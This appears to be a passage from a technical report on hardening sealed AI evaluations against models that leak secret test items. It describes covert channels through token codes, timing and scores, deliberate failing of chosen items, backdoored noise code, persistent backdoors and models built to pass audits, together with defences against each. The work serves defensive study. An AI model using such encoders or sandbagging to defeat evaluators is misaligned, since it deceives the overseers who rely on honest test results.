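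A less demanding option is to let each answer take as long as it needs and keep the enclave running until an agreed hour. This hides the total time, but a host that can see activity during the test may still be able to tell when each answer ends. Even fixed time slots for every item may not hide this, because the chip may draw less power while it waits. The harness could keep the model writing tokens and discard the extra ones, though power use can also depend on the numbers the chip is processing.

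Cloud bills can also leak information, so Roy and colleagues suggest rounding them to multiples of $10 and sending them monthly. A flat fee for the whole evaluation would remove this leak entirely.

A *memory reset* gives the model a fresh prompt for each item and deletes any files or stored calculations from the previous item, so one item can change the total by at most 1. The weights can stay loaded, like the saved copy of a program in Ryoan.

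Running several test items at once is faster but creates more places where information from one item could reach another. *CHANCEL* (Ahmad, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a sandbox in which several users' requests share one read-only copy of a program's data while each has its own private memory. A harness could share the model's weights between items in a similar way. But CHANCEL runs on ordinary processors, so a harness would need comparable protection on the graphics chip.

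The reset fails if the harness puts secret items into other items' prompts. Many tests show the model a few solved examples before each question. If one of those examples is secret, it can influence the model's answers to the whole test. It is safer to use public practice questions as the examples.

### Seeds

The harness should choose the seeds and keep them secret from the tested party. If the tested party knew a seed, it could work out which random draws were extreme and therefore which parts of a coded transcript were likely to contain errors.

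Repeated runs are a bigger problem, because fresh seeds let the receiver average out errors or collect different parts of a message. The harness can prevent this by calculating each seed from the item and a secret key, so the same item always gets the same seed. A second run then reveals almost nothing new if nothing else changes.

This does little against a model that puts nearly all its probability on one token, since the seed hardly affects its output. It also doesn't help when the tested party changes the weights between runs. The evaluator may still want to repeat items with fresh seeds to look for forced tokens. Repeating them is safe if the extra answers stay in the enclave.

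The random numbers must not come from the host either. Ryoan gets them from the processor, because an untrusted operating system could supply numbers already known to an attacker.

### Totals and noise

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could guarantee each side learns only the final result of an evaluation. If that result is the total number correct, the ceiling falls from 500 bits to 9.0. The rule against *item-level release* can fail when totals cover many of the same items. If the evaluator removes one item and publishes a new total for the same model, the difference between the two totals reveals the mark on that item. Fixed seeds make this easier because they keep the other 499 marks the same. Evaluators should therefore replace items in large groups.

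A *coarse total* carries even less information. Rounding to the nearest 25 leaves 21 possible values, or 4.4 bits, and reporting only pass or fail leaves 1 bit. Even that bit can be useful to the company being tested. Suppose an honest version of the model would get 450 items right and the pass mark is 400. If the model deliberately fails hacking items, it will probably pass if the test has well under 60 of them and fail if it has well over 60. The company learns whether hacking is a large part of the test, but it has to be willing to fail.

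A coarse result can also depend on a single item if the score is exactly on a boundary. Adding noise to the total avoids this. With a memory reset, one item changes the total by at most 1, so ε = 0.1 requires Laplace noise with a scale of 10. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14 correct answers, or 2.8 percentage points. If the model could send any total from 0 to 500 with equal probability, the receiver would learn a little over 3 bits on average with this noise, instead of 9 without it.

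Noise protects a single item much better than it protects the test's overall mix of items. Changing one item alters the probability of any result by at most about 11 percent, but changing 120 items could alter it by a factor of up to e¹², or about 160,000. A company that used the total to count hacking items would still learn that they made up roughly a quarter of the test.

How the noise is generated also matters. In *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, Mironov gives the example of noise that is always an even number. Anyone can then tell whether the true count is odd or even, however large the noise is. Ordinary computer arithmetic causes a subtler version of this problem, because the usual method of generating Laplace noise produces some decimals and skips others. Some results are then possible only if the true count is 1, and others only if it is 0.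 Mironov found this flaw in all four general systems available at the time, including Airavat and Fuzz. For test totals, the harness can avoid decimals by using a method designed to generate whole-number noise.

The tested party must not supply the noise. If it knew the random numbers, it could subtract them. Even without knowing them, it could write noise code with a hidden flaw, as *GPM* (Sun and He, 2025) showed. The paper's code adds noise to a list of many numbers. The noise looks like the usual bell curve in every direction except one secret direction, where it falls into thin, evenly spaced layers. Someone who knows that direction can see how far the real data has shifted the layers and so tell, with near-perfect accuracy, which of two similar databases produced the result.

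If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no one without the secret direction can distinguish this noise from genuine noise by any practical test of the output. The proof requires a long list of numbers, so it applies to a harness that releases many noisy statistics together, not to a single total. Sun and He recommend open-source noise code so that others can inspect it. In a sealed evaluation, both sides should be able to read the code, and neither should know the random numbers.

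### Limits on runs

Small leaks add up if the same party's models can be tested repeatedly. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading AI company tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best result. In the running example, 27 exact totals could carry up to 242 bits. Even 27 pass-or-fail results could carry 27 bits, enough to pick out one of 134 million possibilities.

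A *limit on runs*, like a budget of bits, has to cover all versions and all companies together. It should also count runs that end early, because the host can switch off the enclave and ask to start again. The harness should subtract each run's full allowance before the run starts. If the amount subtracted depended on what happened during the run, the remaining budget could carry a signal, as it did in PINQ.

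Limiting the number of runs doesn't make any single release safer, and one full transcript of the test can leak far more than hundreds of total scores. The limit also gives the tested party a reason to encode the most valuable information it can fit into the result of its one permitted run.

### What the restrictions cost

These rules have little effect on a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but they may stop a safety test from measuring the behaviour it was meant to measure. If the harness turns every refusal into a letter, the evaluator can't tell whether the model would refuse a dangerous request. Choosing the right option in a question about a weapon also doesn't show that the model can write usable instructions for making one.

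The model can write freely if its text stays inside the enclave and a judge reduces each answer to one mark. But nobody outside would see the judge's mistakes or signs that the model is encoding information, such as the odd spellings that revealed the trained token codes. Trask and colleagues also list safety tests that examine a model's activations or the probability of each token. These tests can run inside an enclave, but their detailed measurements would have to be limited like any other result before the tested party saw them.

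On a long task, an AI agent might spend hours running commands, editing files and deciding what to do next from what it has just found, so the harness can reset the agent's memory between tasks but not between steps. The harness also can't let the agent use a live website, because the agent's requests could contain the secret task. A simulated website prevents that leak but may make the test less realistic.

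Fixed time slots are especially wasteful for agents. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, most of which take 10 minutes, but the harness allows up to 8 hours for each. Giving every task the full 8 hours would take 800 hours of machine time, compared with about 17 if they all took 10 minutes. The harness could instead allow eight durations, each twice as long as the one before, from just under 4 minutes to 8 hours. Padding would then at most double the time of any task longer than the shortest slot, but the times could leak up to 3 bits per task, or 300 bits in all. It may be cheaper to have someone unconnected to the tested party host the machine, so that the tested party can't see the times.

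Strict rules also make results hard to dispute. A company that receives only the word "fail" can't tell whether its model did badly, the answer key was wrong, or the harness misread the format and replaced every answer with the default. An honest analyst who uses Airavat and declares the wrong range has the same problem. The parties can catch many such mistakes by first running public practice questions through the same harness and releasing those results in full.

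For the secret test, the harness could choose five items at random before the run and release their questions, answers and marks afterwards. With a proper memory reset, those transcripts contain no information about the other 495 items. The evaluator can't reuse those five questions, but the company gets some evidence about how the grading worked. Choosing five items that the model failed would give the company more to dispute, but the model's answers would then affect which items are released. Five random items may miss a grading error that affects only a few questions. An independent reviewer could check the rest and report only whether the result stands, which reveals at most one more bit.

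Another option is to give the evaluator the full transcripts, as in the AVERI pilot, and tell the tested party only whether the model passed. The evaluator can then study refusals, check the grading and look for signs of an encoder. This works only if the tested party accepts that it can't inspect the transcripts for its own secrets. The evaluator also has to be careful about what it publishes, because even one 300-token answer quoted in a public report could carry up to 300 bits about the question behind it if the model used a two-group token code.

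## Fixing or altering the weights before the test

The harness can limit what an encoder sends, but it doesn't remove the encoder. Two other measures deal with the weights. The tested party can commit to one set of weights before anyone chooses the test items, or the enclave can alter the weights before the test to try to break any code they contain.

### Committing to one set of weights

To make a *commitment*, the tested party combines its weights with a secret random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a commitment must reveal nothing about the weights, and the tested party must be unable to match it later with different weights. In the enclave, the harness repeats the calculation on the file it receives and stops if the result differs from the published hash.

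The tested party has to commit to the model's weights before it learns anything about the test items. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that saves money by denying claims and must pass an accuracy audit. If the company sees the auditor's claims first, it can build training data from them. It keeps each claim with the correct decision and adds slightly altered copies marked "deny". A model trained on this data passes the audit but denies nearly all other claims. In one experiment, a model built this way scored over 99 percent on the audit data and under 30 percent on fresh data from the same source. The researchers examined nine published audit schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks.

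Their remedy is to draw the test data after the commitment, independently of the model. In a sealed evaluation, the tested party would then have to choose its list of topics and guess the form of the questions in advance. A wrong guess can make the leak less effective, because the trained token codes worked much less well on unfamiliar prompts.

The evaluator may want to commit to its items too, to prove that it didn't swap in harder ones later. A plain hash isn't safe for this, because a company with a million guessed questions could hash them all within seconds and look for a match. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* puts the hash of each private input into its signed evidence and states that such hashes reveal nothing about the inputs, but this is false when the inputs can be guessed. Adding a secret random number to each item before hashing prevents such matching.

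### Checking the hash in deployment

A company could commit to the weights of a special model made for the test, so somebody also has to check that customers get the same weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes that such a check could catch a state that sneaks a weaker model into an evaluation. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave that serves customers compares the hash of its weights with the one in the public audit log, and stops if they differ.

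*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this without special hardware. The provider publishes the hash alongside its scores, and a customer can later challenge any answer. The provider must then produce a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows, without revealing the weights, that weights with that hash give that answer. The proof can come after the answer, so it needn't slow the service down. However, a language model needs a separate proof for every token, and the researchers demonstrated the method only on small models. Random challenges follow the 3/*p* rule, so about 300 would probably expose a provider that used other weights for 1 percent of its answers.

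*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) assigns the hash comparison to the cloud provider and notes that this fails when a developer uses its own computers.

The hash also has to cover any LoRA weights, the system prompt and the sampling settings, as well as the main weights file. The paper *the name is not the model* describes a service whose safety depended on which backend a router sent the request to, which a hash of the weights would not have covered. The paper examines one service with a sample of 100, and claims only that this can happen. In a sealed evaluation, the part left out of the hash could be a system prompt that switches on an encoder.

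### An encoder in the public product

If the encoder was already in the weights when the tested company committed to them, every hash will match. The commitment forces the company to ship the encoder to customers, but doesn't remove it.

The loss of quality could be as small as it was for Phi-4, so maintaining the encoder may be the bigger problem. Companies keep training their models, which can destroy a token code, so the company would have to reinstall the encoder before each release or design it to survive further training.

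The company would also get fewer attempts. The ten-version scheme for learning every item's topic would need ten public releases. With a release every three months, the tenth would come more than two years after the first, and the evaluator might have replaced the items by then.

Evaluators often test models before release, which leaves a loophole. A company could submit a candidate with an encoder, collect the results, and then release a different version, saying it had made improvements. The score wouldn't apply to the new version, but the items would already have leaked. Testing only models that are already public would close the loophole, but the results would come too late to decide whether a release is safe. The evaluator could instead count every unreleased candidate against the bit budget. If a state never releases its model, there is no public copy to check.

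Anyone with access to the weights might discover the encoder. Westphal and colleagues studied codes based on a model's internal representation of tokens. They trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict the secret from the model's activations, and these were up to 33 percent more accurate on compromised models than on the originals. But the secret was a random key, which an honest model has little need to represent as it writes. An encoder that leaks only the subject of a question would be harder to expose this way, because an honest model also has to represent the subject to answer the question, so a probe would find it in both models.

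If the encoder acts only on text that looks like a test item, the company will also want to hide the rule that identifies such text. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that cryptography can't keep this rule secret if the model learned it only from labelled examples. An investigator with the weights and the same number of labelled examples could learn the rule by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked well and resisted reconstruction.

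This is of limited use to an evaluator. The investigator needs examples already labelled by whether the encoder acted on them, so somebody must already have noticed the encoder. The proof also doesn't cover a company that writes the rule directly into the weights, and knowing the rule doesn't remove the encoder.

### Further training in the enclave

The enclave could instead try to destroy the encoder without finding it. Meier and colleagues trained their fully fine-tuned *TrojanStego* models further on ordinary examples. After about 1,500 examples, less than half a percent of the 405,181 used to install the code, the share of correct bits had fallen from 96 to 65 percent, and no key came through intact. After 7,000 examples, the share was 50 percent in both Llama and Ministral, which was the researchers' baseline for random guessing.

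The models had probably lost the key by the 1,500th example, since 65 percent is below the 71 percent a model could reach without it.

But Meier and colleagues hadn't trained this encoder to survive, and they say a future attacker could make it more persistent. Other backdoors do survive further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a way to choose trigger words so that later training on harmless data reinforces the backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that keeps the trigger fixed and adjusts the weights so that the backdoor is more compatible with further training. An encoder for test items has to respond to questions the evaluator wrote, so the tested party can't choose trigger words for it. That party could still imitate the evaluator's retraining in its own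 laboratory and keep the version of the encoder that survived best.

Finding suitable training examples is another problem. Meier and colleagues had the original, honest Llama and Ministral, but the evaluator has no honest version of a secret model. The supplied model's own answers would contain the code, so training on them might teach the model the code again. Answers written by people or by another model avoid this, but they also pull the supplied model towards their writer's style and level of ability. The questions should be public practice ones, since training on the secret items would spoil the test.

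The evaluator can't easily tell whether the retraining worked, because it doesn't know what code to look for. It could get a rough idea by planting a token code of its own in a copy of the supplied model, retraining the copy, and counting how many bits still get through. This would show how much retraining a simple code can withstand, though a code designed to last would withstand more.

### Data stored in spare digits

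Some methods for cleaning weights deal with a different kind of hidden message. A common format stores each weight in 32 bits, 23 of which hold the digits of the number. The last few of these 23 bits hardly affect what the model does, so an attacker can replace them with bits from another file. In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) hid malicious programs of up to 9 megabytes this way in four models, two for text and two for images.

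GrayShield overwrites the last 19 of the 23 bits with a pattern that doesn't depend on the hidden file. If the file is stored only in those bits, this erases all of it, so no error-correcting code can recover it. The four models' accuracy changed by less than 1 percent. The researchers tested only models with 86 to 125 million weights in the 32-bit format, while large language models usually use shorter formats with fewer spare bits.

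A file stored in spare digits does nothing until another program extracts it, and an approved harness contains no such program. An encoder, by contrast, is part of the model's calculation and depends on the same leading digits that the model uses to answer questions. GrayShield leaves most of each weight's value intact, so if the model still answers chemistry questions as well as before, it can probably still encode them.

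The table compares GrayShield with three other treatments that Foundjem and colleagues tried. Before treatment, practically all the stored bits were readable.

| Treatment | Stored bits read correctly afterwards (chance is 50%) | Effect on a trained token code |
|---|---|---|
| GrayShield | 50.3% | No known test |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 50.1% | No known test |
| Fine-tuning on 256 clean samples | 54.7% | Down to chance after 7,000 examples (Meier and colleagues) |
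| Random noise | 68.5%, with wide variation | No known test |

Fine-tuning cleaned the spare digits less thoroughly than GrayShield or quantisation, but it is the only one of the four methods that researchers are known to have tried on a token code. It works by changing the model's behaviour, and an encoder is part of that behaviour.

Quantisation and random noise might disrupt a delicate encoder, such as one that relies on a 51 to 49 percent preference between two words. An encoder that puts 99 percent of the probability on one word would be much harder to disrupt without damaging the model's ordinary skills. The tested party can also try standard kinds of quantisation and train the encoder to withstand them. It can't predict the exact noise if the enclave generates the random numbers after the commitment, but it can train the encoder to tolerate noise of a similar size.

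### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of defence to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The paper proves that the defence can work for some simple prediction tasks, even against backdoors that nobody can detect.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, you pick a random number *u*, ask the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and have it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61 percent of the time, so if you repeat this with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct. Because you never ask the program for *x* + *y* directly, a fault planted on that sum doesn't affect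 the result.

Goldwasser and colleagues do something similar with models that predict a number. If the true relationship is close to a straight line, they can query the model at two random points on a line through the input they care about, then extrapolate from the two predictions to that input. They repeat this and take the median. The result is nearly the same whichever accurate model the supplier provided. This helps the evaluator because a supplier can't send a message through a choice of model that doesn't affect the output.

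The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a few samples. The correct answers must follow a simple known pattern, such as a straight line, a polynomial, or a rule dominated by a few simple components, and the user must know how the inputs are distributed. Nobody knows of such a pattern for chemistry exam questions. Free text is even harder because a question can have thousands of good answers, and a token code works by choosing among them.

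Even the straight-line method lets the supplier send some signal through the answer. In its basic version, the answer is accurate only to within a margin, and the supplier can fully control where in that margin it falls. This is harmless to a user who only needs a good prediction, but in an evaluation it creates a covert channel, which the harness would have to close by rounding the answer.

### Whether the altered model is still the model under test

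A company can fairly object that the evaluator would no longer be testing its model. Further training might weaken the model, change what it refuses, or bring out abilities it hadn't shown, as it did for some honest models in the sandbagging experiments.

Quantisation also affects scores. Schnabl and colleagues let the enclave quantise a model and sign a statement that links the hashes of the two versions. They treat an audit of the quantised version as a valid approximation of auditing the original. Their quantised Llama got 51.4 percent on a knowledge test, and the paper gives two figures for the unquantised model, 54.6 and 58.9 percent. On 500 items, that is a difference of 16 to 38 correct answers, which could easily decide whether a model passes.

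The company could avoid the objection by releasing the altered version to its customers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that their preparation step could also cover fine-tuning, so the signed statement could link the altered weights to the original commitment. But few companies would want to sell a model that an outside evaluator had retrained.

Another reply is to run both the original and the altered model on the secret items in the enclave and compare their scores. If the scores are close, the altered model is a reasonable stand-in for the original. But close scores don't show that the alteration removed an encoder, because a token code may not affect the score.

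Comparing the original and altered models' scores can also leak information about the test. With 500 items, two exact totals have 501 × 501 possible combinations and can carry up to 17.9 bits, twice as much as one total. The second total also helps the tested party, which couldn't tell from a score of 443 alone whether the test had eight hacking items or was slightly harder. If retraining has removed the deliberate failures, the altered model's score of about 450 shows what the original would have scored without them. The gap of seven then points to about eight hacking items, though other effects of the retraining could make that estimate too high or too low.

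The harness could instead release the altered model's total and state only whether the original came within ten items of it. This lowers the ceiling to 10 bits. If the alteration destroyed the encoder, the original model can deliberately send only the one bit about whether the scores were close. The tested party could still use that bit, for example by making the original fail badly when the test has many hacking items. Giving the comparison only to the evaluator would remove this bit too, as long as the evaluator doesn't reveal it through what it publishes or does next.

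The harness could also compare the two versions on public practice questions and release those results in full. The comparison reveals nothing about the secret items if the harness keeps the practice run separate from them. It would show the company and the evaluator roughly how much the alteration changes the model's ordinary performance, though it would be less reliable for a model that recognises practice questions and behaves differently on them.
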